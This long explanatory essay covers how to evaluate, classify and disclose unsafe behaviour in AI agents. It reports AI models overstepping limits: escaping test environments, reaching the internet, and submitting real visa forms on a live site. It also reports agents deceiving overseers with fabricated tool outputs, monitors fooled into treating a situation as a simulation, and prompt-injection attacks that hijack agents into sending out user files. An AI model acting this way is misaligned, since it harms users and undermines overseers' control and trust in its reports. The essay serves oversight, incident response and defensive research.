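Some of developers' reasons for limiting access are good. A careless tester can cause more harm with a model whose filters have been removed. The incidents Anthropic investigated took place in test environments that an outside partner had built. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the conditions the company now sets for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, testers must isolate cybersecurity evaluations from the internet and check the isolation before each one. They must also state in the prompt what the model may touch, and monitor each run so that they can end it if the model goes beyond that.

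Theft is another risk, because every copy of the weights or of a secret document gives attackers another place to steal it from. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Logs also contain other people's words. A customer who asked an assistant about an illness did not agree to let a research team read the conversation. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a compromise Anthropic has tried, in which three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations without receiving the raw transcripts. The data covered consumer plans and left out API and enterprise customers. Such a study could not have found the mail assistant's leaks, because the company that built the assistant uses the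 model through the API.

Outsiders find it harder to judge claims of commercial secrecy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, on why the company removed so much from a METR report about the pace of its research. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, but he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. His argument is plausible for research methods but much weaker for a tool-dependent flaw, because telling customers that a model leaks files when it has a send tool reveals almost nothing about how to train a better model.

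### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its 2026 incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Both sides can agree to extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

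These terms are wider than those METR had at OpenAI a few weeks earlier. According to METR's statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and paid nothing for the work, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Some of the transcripts contained false tool outputs that the agents had deliberately produced. The terms excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, so the investigators could describe what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but could not say whether better filters would have stopped them.

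Transcripts from outside the incident period show whether a behaviour is new. If the mail assistant leaked nine files in June, someone who reads only June's logs cannot tell whether it had been leaking files since January. It also matters that staff are free to talk, because engineers often know about a changed setting or an ignored alert that no log records.

The agreement was useful before METR had published anything. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed, and that the batch contained a fourth incident. Anthropic might have found the incident anyway, but having to hand over complete records gave it a reason to look again.

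In its announcement, Anthropic mentions access to transcripts and staff, two of the four kinds of access on METR's July list. It describes the access as wide-ranging, so METR may also be able to run the models or search the training data, but Anthropic doesn't promise either. It also doesn't say what it may remove from the final report. As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications included no report on these incidents.

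Reviewers' right to publish deserves as much attention as their access. METR saw extensive internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is separate from the incident investigation. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, but METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing.

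An evaluator who reports a finding should state what they had access to and who could change the text before publication. "We found no further cases" means little if the evaluator read only one week of logs, and readers can't take someone's veto over the text into account if the report doesn't mention it.

### Repairing a model that the developer hosts

A developer that hosts its model can withdraw a tool it supplies, add a safeguard or switch to another version of the model, and the change reaches every customer at once.

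Withdrawing a tool is the fastest and most certain of these, because a model cannot send mail without a send tool. But every customer who relied on the tool loses it, including those who never had a problem. In the mail example, the developer can't withdraw the send tool because it belongs to the company. The company can remove it the same day, or set the harness to prompt the employee before sending any message.

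A safeguard takes longer but disrupts fewer people. In the month after its first disclosure, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that labels actions as allowed or forbidden, for its internal test environments. When a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such filters don't change the model's tendency, and they can fail. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led them to treat the situation as a simulation.

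Replacing the version is the only one of the three that may change the tendency itself. When Anthropic recreated part of that incident, the original model was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still too high for any customer to consider the problem fixed. Every deployer also has to test again when the version changes. The evaluator should ask the developer to keep the old version available for a while, because nobody can check the original finding without it.

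### Released weights

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and ask sharing platforms to remove the old one, but it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded, and it may not know who has them. CAISI reported in September 2025 that downloads of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

Each organisation that uses the weights must then act on its own copy. A hosting company, which runs the model as a service for others, can switch to the corrected weights or add a filter. A fine-tuner, who has trained the model further for a special purpose, has to test whether the behaviour survived that training and repeat the training on the corrected version. A deployer can restrict tools and permissions without waiting for either. The hosting company's customers will probably not hear of the problem unless the company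 does.

A filter on the developer's own service doesn't protect people who run the model elsewhere. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 makes the related point that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can misuse it by getting around its safeguards, including trained refusals, however well those refusals resist clever prompts. An honest deployer doesn't want to remove the refusals, but may still lack the filters that the developer runs alongside the model.

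Open weights have advantages for disclosure. An evaluator can keep the exact file, so the developer cannot change the model between the report and the check. Independent teams can repeat the test without anyone's permission, and a deployer with enough skill can try to fix the behaviour by training the model further.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek models as agents

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. The evaluation compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 sets of tests. One part measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while it works for someone else.

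In such a test, the agent receives an ordinary task, like summarising a user's mail, and simulated tools for doing it. One message contains the attacker's instructions, and the evaluator checks whether the agent carried them out. CAISI had earlier added several attacks to AgentDojo, an open framework for these tests. In one, the hidden instructions told the agent to send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient.

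CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on the American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

CAISI's summary gives the multiple without the two rates behind it, which makes it less informative. The same multiple could come from rates of 1% and 12% or of 8% and 96%. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its mail needs to know which pair is closer to the truth.

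Filters on hosted services could also account for part of the twelvefold difference in CAISI's comparison. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the testers ran downloaded DeepSeek weights instead of using the vendor's service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 cannot be downloaded, so CAISI must have reached them through a service, which may have had its own filters. The fairest comparison would be with gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, but the summary gives no separate hijacking result for it. CAISI's comparison is still useful to a company choosing between downloading DeepSeek and renting GPT-5, since those are the systems it would run. However, it is poor evidence about the cause of the difference or about DeepSeek's own hosted product.

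The announcement was also openly political. CAISI did the work under a presidential plan that directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The government's stake in the result doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it makes independent replication more valuable. Other teams can download the same DeepSeek models and use the additions to AgentDojo that CAISI has released, although some of the tests were private.

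CAISI's newer work shows that some open-weight agents are harder to hijack than others. Its evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 focused mainly on capability, but its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 tested hijacking again. The testers hid instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events or documents. For each model, they used one set of cases to find the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then measured how well that attack worked on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

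The testers also used an automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones, which again had their filters on. This test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so the ranking is tentative.

The GLM-5.2 report is much clearer than the DeepSeek summary about what CAISI ran. It names the compressed version of the weights, states that CAISI used its own servers and warns that the developer's service or other hosts could give different results, especially in security tests. The testers also reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly. Outside evaluators can do the same with little effort, which helps them avoid reporting a badly configured model as unsafe.

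### Publishing a flaw that nobody can withdraw

Flaws are usually kept private because a fix will soon reach the people at risk. When a model's weights have been released, a period of silence gives the developer and the large hosting companies time to act, but it doesn't help organisations that run the model without anyone knowing who they are. Those organisations can learn of the problem only from a public warning, which would also inform misusers, who may keep a vulnerable copy or look for companies that still run one.

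How long to delay publication depends mainly on whether the flaw needs an attacker. The invented mail assistant leaks files during ordinary work. Suppose 300 companies of the same size run its model on their own machines, and each leaks the 5 to 17 messages a day that the evaluator estimated. Then 30 days of silence would allow 45,000 to 153,000 more leaks. Publishing the flaw would give outsiders little to exploit, because they cannot easily make an employee ask for the wrong file. The finder should therefore warn the public early, after giving the main hosts a few days to prepare.

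The argument for waiting is stronger for hijacking. There may be almost no victims before someone publishes a working attack, but afterwards attackers can target every unrepaired copy. Filters and new versions will reach some deployers quickly and others never. The argument weakens if attackers are already using the flaw or if several people have found it independently.

A finder can also warn the public without giving the technical details, as Project Zero does for software. CAISI's DeepSeek announcement named the models, the kind of attack and the damage, but did not print the attack text. This was enough information for a company to remove the send tool from an agent. However, readers cannot check the result themselves and have to trust the notice, and a developer who disputes the finding can call it vague. Giving the full test to a few hosting companies and an independent evaluator partly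 answers this objection.

Withholding the details also protects less as time passes. Once a notice reveals that attackers can hijack an agent built on a particular open-weight model through calendar invitations, a capable attacker can download the model and search for the method with no developer watching for suspicious requests. A finder should therefore assume that after a partial warning, attackers will be searching for the method while deployers are still trying to protect their systems. The warning should include a defence that deployers can use the same day, such as removing a tool or requiring a person to approve each outgoing message.

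## Classifying the finding and writing the report

Once a colleague has reproduced the result, the evaluator has to decide what kind of problem it is. Companies and agencies send different kinds of problem to different people, and a report sent to the wrong people can wait for weeks. To do this, the evaluator needs to know whether harm has occurred, whether it takes an attacker to trigger the behaviour, which component must change, and how many deployments use the same configuration.

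### Harm, attackers, components and deployments

Harm comes first because it determines how quickly others must act. In the invented mail example, a customer received a confidential price list, so the company already has an incident. The test could not show whether there were others, because its nine messages went to a dummy server. Suppose the company searches its sent mail for the ten working days since it introduced the assistant and finds that 38 confidential files went to outside addresses. The evaluator's estimate of 5 to 17 violations a day implied 50 to 170 over that period, so violations were probably more common in the test tasks than in real use. But the company had known of only one leak, and it should switch off the send tool without waiting for the report.

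Next, the evaluator asks whether the behaviour needs an attacker. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for NIST's May workshop, proposed two categories. The first covers attacks on the AI system, such as stealing the model, poisoning its training data or planting instructions in what it reads (prompt injection). The second covers harm from misuse or malfunction, such as invented facts or a model that achieves its goal as literally stated but defeats the purpose. According to MeriTalk, NIST may divide its main incident-response guide in the same way.

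Misuse also involves a person with bad intentions, so "attacker" can mean two things. A stranger who hides commands in a message is attacking the mail assistant. An employee who uses the assistant to write fraudulent invoices is attacking somebody else, without compromising the assistant's security. Neither kind of attacker was involved when the price list was sent.

Before ruling out an attacker, the evaluator should open every file and message that the model read before each violation and search for text that could have worked as a command. Some cases are ambiguous. For example, last year's price list might contain a colleague's note, "send this to customers once approved". The colleague meant no harm, but the model may have obeyed the note. The report should quote the note and leave the classification open.

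The evaluator uses the extra test arms and the logs to find out which component must change. If the search tool drops the confidential marking from its results, the company's engineers have to repair the tool. If the model receives the marking and sends the file anyway, the developer has to correct the model's behaviour, although the company can protect itself sooner by making the harness hold any marked file. The report should name both the component at fault and the one that can be changed fastest.

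When two components conflict, it matters which one gets changed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga says that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet. The models' instructions described an offline simulation. Disconnecting the machines would have made the instructions accurate, while correcting only the instructions would have left the models with internet access.

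An evaluator who finds a problem can rarely tell how many deployments share the configuration. The company knows about its own assistant, but the developer may be able to see which customers give the model both a search tool and a send tool. The evaluator therefore describes the configuration precisely enough for the developer to look for others like it. The evaluator can also run the same tasks in a plain harness with generic instructions. If the violations continue, other companies probably have the problem too. If they stop, the company's own set-up may be the cause. Even a single company may struggle to count its agents, which is one reason participants in NIST's workshop stressed detailed records of models, agents and outside dependencies, as ExecutiveGov reports.

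### The federal guidance of October 2026

The closest thing to an official classification for agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence" here covers all AI, not only superhuman systems. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order directs US agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

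The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards must serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and they may be explicit or implicit. The event can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation.

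In a control incident the AI system is the source, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. A control incident may also not involve computer security at all. The agencies' examples include agents that operate physical machinery without authorisation, contact outsiders or make payments.

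A control near-miss is an event that nearly became a control incident. The agencies want organisations to record near-misses because they can reveal weak controls before those controls fail. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that a collection of near-misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows a single failure.

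"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. If a stranger's hidden text makes the agent send a file, the agencies treat the action as instructed. They do the same when the action results from a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody has built into the model. Such attacks are therefore not control incidents, although they may well be cybersecurity incidents.

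TechRadar's contributor calls this exclusion a blind spot. He also objects that the agencies' list of things to monitor omits the accounts, access tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. His company sells security services to possible victims, so he stands to gain from the argument, but his second objection is sound. In the mail example, the records of the employee's account would list every message sent from it, even if the assistant's log were incomplete.

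The exclusion itself is easier to defend, because a hijacked agent and an agent that exceeds its task unprompted need different fixes, and counting them together would make the statistics hard to use. In practice, though, investigators may not yet know on the first day whether the agent read a hostile instruction, so the organisation has to collect the same evidence in either case and choose the label later.

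#### Evidence and root causes

The document contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. To prepare, organisations limit each agent to the access its task needs, state those limits in its instructions, rehearse their response and open a channel for reports from outsiders. For detection, they monitor the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, using monitors that the agent cannot reach. The response practices cover evidence and shutdown, and the recovery practices cover checks before a restart. The last three practices cover telling affected parties, the government and the public.

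For anyone writing a report, preserving evidence matters most. According to National Law Review, organisations should preserve the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the environment it ran in, and the environment and network logs, as far as an investigation needs them. They should also keep the tool calls that the system rejected. The logs must be timestamped, tamper-resistant and detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning.

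People should then verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Hoefer notes that the agencies also want a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. In the root-cause analysis for the mail assistant, investigators would start with "the model attached the wrong file" and then ask why the assistant could read that file, why it could write to any outside address, and why nobody saw the message before it left.

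Before restarting an agent, the organisation should check that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the recorded events. A replay is a good test of a filter with fixed rules, which should block the same message every time. But a model that leaks in one run out of 22 will usually not leak in a single replay, so the organisation needs a new set of runs to find out whether the model's tendency to leak has changed.

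National Law Review points out that keeping all this evidence may conflict with a company's rules on deleting data and protecting privacy, and advises companies to plan for legal privilege, which can keep an investigation's findings out of court. Hoefer sees the same tension, since a candid account of what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. A company can reduce the conflict by putting the configuration, runs and results in a factual report that the developer can use, and the lawyers' judgments about fault in a separate document.

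The guidance applies only loosely to a company with a mail assistant. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. Laws that require companies to report incidents use their own definitions.

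### One behaviour in several classes

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's live website 20 times in May and August. The model had been filling out a practice copy of the form, and when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications. Hoefer uses the case as an example of a control incident, since nobody had hacked the model and the department said its systems were never compromised. The model was supposed to fill out the form in the practice environment, and doing so on the live site made it a control incident.

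The invented mail assistant shows how far the class can move while the model stays the same.

| Configuration | What happens | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, with the files in the prompt | The model leaves the price list out | No flaw observed |
| Search and send tools, with a dummy mail server | The model sends the list, but nothing leaves the test | Flaw |
| Both tools in live use, with an employee approving each message | The employee notices the attachment and cancels | Near-miss |
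| Both tools in live use, without approval | The customer receives the list | Incident, and possibly a control incident |
| Both tools in live use, with a stranger's command in an incoming message | The stranger receives the list | Exploited vulnerability and cybersecurity incident, but not a control incident |

The live leak meets most of the federal definition. The company had forbidden the action, and the employee had asked for "the latest figures" without directing the assistant to that file. It is harder to decide whether the action was "significant", because the agencies set no threshold. One outdated price list might not qualify, but 38 files in ten days probably would.

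Read literally, the definition could also cover the runs with the dummy server, since it includes evaluations and does not require an outside victim. But every test that found unsafe behaviour would then count as a control incident, which would give organisations a reason to test less. It is more sensible to treat an action as significant only when it goes beyond what the evaluator built the test to contain. The visa applications meet that standard, unlike the nine messages, which stayed inside the test.

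The evaluator should therefore classify each configuration separately in the report. A single label for the whole finding would either alarm customers who use the model only for text or reassure those whose assistants are already sending files.

### Severity scores

Security teams usually rank vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score from 0 to 10, where 9 or more is critical. The scorer chooses from fixed options for how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. Other options describe the damage to the confidentiality and correctness of data and to the availability of the system.

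Suppose a stranger's message can make the invented mail assistant send out confidential files. The CVSS 3.1 formula is simple enough to work by hand. The attack arrives over a network, is easy, needs no privileges and requires an employee to start the assistant. These properties give 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84. A complete loss of confidentiality with no other damage gives 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The sum is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5, a medium score.

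The formula has no term for how often the attack works. The score is 6.5 whether the hijacking succeeds in 2% of attempts or in 90%. The scorer could rate the attack as difficult, which replaces 0.77 with 0.44 and lowers the score to 5.3, but that setting has only two values and doesn't measure the success rate. Version 4.0 adds another two-value setting for attacks that depend on special conditions, including those that may need several attempts.

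A low success rate means different things with and without an attacker, so a single score cannot represent both cases. An attacker who can send 50 messages, each with an independent 2% chance of success, will succeed at least once about 64% of the time, so the low rate offers little protection. When the behaviour happens by accident, the rate directly determines how many people it harms.

CVSS fits the accidental leak even less well, because there is no attacker whose position, privileges or difficulties the scorer could describe, and treating the employee as one would be absurd. Customers can adjust a CVSS score for their own systems, which helps with differences between configurations, but public advisories usually give the unadjusted score.

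In the federal guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own severity scale and leave a common one to future work. They suggest that the score depend on the agent's actions and their effect on internal or external systems.

A plainer method is to report four things separately: how often the behaviour occurs per run, how many such runs take place, whether anyone can undo the result, and which permissions the model needs. The table does this for two invented examples, the mail assistant and a calendar assistant that deletes real appointments.

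| | Mail assistant | Calendar assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per run | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Exposure | About 200 tasks of this kind a day; 38 leaks in ten working days | About 50 tasks of this kind a day |
| Reversibility | None once the recipient has read the file | An administrator can restore the calendar in minutes |
| Permissions needed | Reading confidential files; writing to outside addresses without approval | Editing one calendar |

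The calendar assistant makes about 15 mistakes a day, all of which can be reversed. The mail assistant makes about four, but these are leaks and can't be reversed, which is the reason to start with it. A team that ranked the assistants by number of mistakes would start with the calendar instead, and multiplying the four entries into one score would hide the reason to start with the mail.

There is a precedent for considering reversibility. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, written for US government agencies, classify an incident by its effect on operations, its effect on information and how recoverable the damage is.

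The permissions entry also lets readers check whether their own assistant is exposed. It lists the privileges the deployer has given the model, whereas privileges in CVSS are those an attacker must already have. This leak can't happen if an assistant can't write to outside addresses, so a company whose assistant can do so knows which setting to change.

This method doesn't give a busy team a single number to sort by, and it lacks CVSS's two decades of use. If the unsafe behaviour requires an attacker and the recipient sorts reports by CVSS score, the evaluator should include a CVSS score and put the success rate next to it.

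### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

An organisation that records only harm will have little to study until something goes badly wrong. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists events in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, whether or not anyone was harmed. A copy from June 2026 contained 44. METR uses "incident" more loosely than the definition that requires harm, loss or a breach of policy.

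METR grades each event on two scales: overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception, which is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on the oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from agents that stayed within the task to agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. This is a practical way to grade an event that harmed no one, because an organisation can see from the grade whether its existing monitoring would have been enough.

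Of the 44 events, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 events. That is reassuring about the known events, but the catalogue is much less likely to include any in which an agent did erase the evidence.

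The numbers cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. Eighteen events came from METR's own tests. METR judged more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating and chose the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 events came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI post. The difference probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes, and it is not a ranking of the two companies. Two more events came anonymously from companies in METR's assessment. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and warns that it cannot rule out worse events that companies missed or did not disclose.

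The fine grading also has a weakness, because Claude Opus 4.7 placed each event within its tier and seven of the events involved that same model. METR publishes the grading instructions and the individual scores, so others can repeat the grading with a different model.

The mail assistant's leaks would probably not qualify for this catalogue. If the model overlooked the confidential marking, it didn't knowingly exceed its task, and it hid nothing. It would receive low marks on both scales even though it sent 38 files to the wrong people. METR's scales measure how hard an agent is to control, so an evaluator has to report the damage separately.

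### What the reporting forms collect

Evaluators usually have to fit their finding into somebody else's form. FLARE-AI, a paper by Longpre and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, compared 12 reporting systems. Their forms ranged from seven fields, in OpenAI's security form, to 53, in the form used by MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI. Most lack separate fields for the model's version and access route, and only three systems allow anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the problem or is about to, although recipients described this information as critical for setting priorities.

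A longer form can collect more detail, but people may not finish it. Among the 49 experts, from 32 organisations, those who file reports wanted few questions, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to act.

The team designed FLARE-AI to satisfy both groups. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers to the first two determine which questions appear next. A yes to the third stops the normal process and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Only six fields are compulsory, but a thorough finder can fill in up to 30.

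The system then produces a report that both people and software can read. The finder can just download it, or send it at once to the developers, security agencies and incident databases they choose. FLARE-AI does not store the report, which leaves the finder in control and avoids a central collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. When a behaviour affects several companies' products, sending them all the same report would save a lot of work.

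There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used early prototypes to file reports on real flaws they had found, and the team corrected confusing terms and added missing options such as "unknown". Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination than the existing forms. The experts came mainly from North America and Europe. In the team's comparison, which used criteria it chose, FLARE-AI covers 22 kinds of information and the next most complete form covers 21.

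Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through a supply chain, for instance when one company builds on another's API or further trains that company's model. This gap matters particularly for tool-dependent behaviour, and the mail assistant is an example of such a flaw. Until forms have proper fields for tools and permissions, the evaluator should write a separate report and attach it to whatever form the recipient uses.

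### A report on the mail assistant

The following report is invented throughout. It is addressed to the model's developer and contains much more than most published accounts of incidents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | With search and send tools, the model sometimes sends confidential files to outside addresses during ordinary work, against its instructions |
| Class | Incident in live use. We found no attacker or planted instruction. The model needs correcting; a harness rule can prevent the leak sooner. We don't know how many other deployments are affected |
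| Model version | General model, release of 15 September 2026, temperature 0.7 |
| Access route | The developer's API, European service; not the chat website |
| Instructions | Full text attached. They forbid sending anything from a file marked confidential to an address outside the company |
| Tools | Search, which returns files and old messages; send, which sends mail with attachments. Technical descriptions of both attached |
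| Permissions | Search can read whatever the employee can read. Send uses the employee's account and can write to any address |
| Harness | The company's own, version 2.3. It carries out every tool call without asking for approval |
| Safeguards | None in the company's harness. We cannot see whether the developer runs a filter |
| Test | 200 office tasks, one run each, written before we saw any results. A violation is a message to an outside address that contains material from a marked file. A person read every violation |
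| Result with both tools | 9 of 200 (4.5%; 95% interval 2.4% to 8.3%, Wilson's method). The dummy server accepted all nine messages |
| Replication | A colleague found 5 of 200 on new tasks with the same configuration |
| Repeated runs | We ran the nine failed tasks 20 more times each and saw 63 violations in 180 runs (35%) |
| Result with search only | 3 of 200 written messages broke the rule |
| Where the behaviour did not appear | Text only: 0 of 200. Send tool only, with the files in the prompt: 0 of 200. In each case the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% |
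| Not tested | Other model versions, languages other than English, and a harness that asks for approval |
| Live use | 38 confidential files went to outside addresses in ten working days. Nobody can recall them |
| Withheld | Names of employees and customers, and the contents of the real files. The test files are synthetic, and we confirmed that the behaviour occurs with them |

The results for the separate tools help the developer locate the problem. The difference between nine violations with both tools and none with the send tool alone is unlikely to be chance. The attached logs show that the search results included the confidential marking in all nine cases, so the model seems to overlook the marking when it arrives through the search tool. It is unclear whether the send tool adds to the problem, because the difference between nine violations with both tools and three with the search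 tool alone could easily be chance.

Clean results belong in the report for the same reason. They warn the developer that a text-only test will probably show nothing wrong.

The developer can use the repeated runs to estimate how many attempts it needs to reproduce a violation. A single run of one of the nine tasks has roughly a 65% chance of showing no violation, and running all nine once should produce about three violations. If every task had the same 35% rate, the chance of seeing none in those nine runs would be only about 2%, so a clean result would suggest that the two configurations differ.

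The evaluator withholds little beyond personal and commercial information. The developer needs the instructions, the tool descriptions and the tasks, but not the real customers' names. The evaluator repeated the test with the synthetic files before sending them, because a synthetic price list may lack whatever caused the model to overlook the marking. If the finding had involved a hijacking, the evaluator would have sent the attack text to the developer through a secure channel and left it out of any version for other companies.

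An employee in a hurry might have sent this instead:

> Your AI leaked one of our confidential documents. We asked it to email a customer and it attached a secret file. This is a critical vulnerability that affects all your users. Please fix it immediately.

The first two sentences are true, but the developer can do almost nothing with them. Its staff don't know which model version to load or which tools to connect. If they build a mail tool, they won't know whether one clean run is evidence against the reported behaviour. They also can't tell whether the model chose the wrong file or the company's harness attached it.

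The third sentence makes things worse. Calling the leak a "vulnerability" sends the message to a security team that will look for an attacker and find none. "All your users" is false, since the evaluator found no violations without the search tool, and the exaggeration gives a sceptical reader a reason to doubt the rest. The developer also cannot search for the customers who are at risk, because the message does not describe the configuration they share. If the developer releases a new version anyway, nobody can show that the leak has become rarer, because nobody recorded how often it happened before.

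## Telling the developer and coordinating a fix

After finishing a report, an evaluator should first tell whoever can stop the harm, then whoever can fix its cause. These are often different organisations. In the invented mail example, the company can switch off the send tool in minutes, but only the developer can correct a model that overlooks confidential markings.

Sometimes the evaluator can stop the harm without asking anyone. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during cybersecurity evaluations of OpenAI's models. UK AISI stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity about an hour after detecting it. Waiting for OpenAI's permission would have prolonged it. UK AISI also shared the details with OpenAI.

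### Whom to tell

The test results usually show who should receive the report.

| What the tests show | Tell first | Then tell |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour persists in a plain harness with the same tools | The model's developer | Known deployers that give the model those tools |
| The harness carries out an action it should have held | The harness's maker | Deployers that use the same harness |
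| One company's permissions or instructions cause the behaviour | That company | The harness's maker, if the settings are its defaults |
| Several vendors' products behave the same way | A coordinator such as CERT/CC | Each vendor, on a date the coordinator sets |

A finder outside the company may know much less. The customer who received the price list knows only which company sent it, so he should tell that company and let it identify the model.

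Software researchers report flaws to only a few recipients. Google Project Zero (2019) says in its disclosure FAQ that it reports to the vendor or open-source project responsible for the fix, and normally refuses to share reports with other affected organisations that ask for them. When reports were shared more widely under embargo, it found that leaks became more likely, patches came more slowly and recipients were chosen inconsistently.

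The argument for waiting until a fix exists before warning deployers is weaker for tool-dependent behaviour, because a deployer can often protect itself without the fix. A company that learns its assistant may leak files can remove the send tool the same day. To do so, it needs to know the model and the combination of tools, but not the test. The evaluator can therefore send the full report to the developer and a two-line warning to other deployers.

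A coordinator is most useful when competitors share a flaw. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reports a flaw shared by coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A lone researcher would struggle to get those four companies to agree on a publication date.

### Responsibility for the model and for the system

Who should receive a report also depends on who is responsible for making an AI system safe. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with few exceptions, nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing where people use it. A phishing email, one of their examples, reads like an ordinary email, and the harm lies in a linked page or an attachment that never reaches the model. The model could avoid writing such emails only by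 refusing to write emails at all. They would put the defences in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. This suggests that a finder should write to whoever runs the system around the model.

Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also say that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to any blanket rule for putting safety measures in the model or in the system, because some work best in one and some in the other.

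Holding the developer responsible as well makes practical sense, because only the developer can retrain a closed model, and one correction can reach every customer. If each deployer had to find and block the same leak, hundreds of companies would repeat the work, and the least careful would be the last to block it. But the developer cannot know every company's rules about outside addresses, and a deployer with no responsibility would have little reason to limit permissions.

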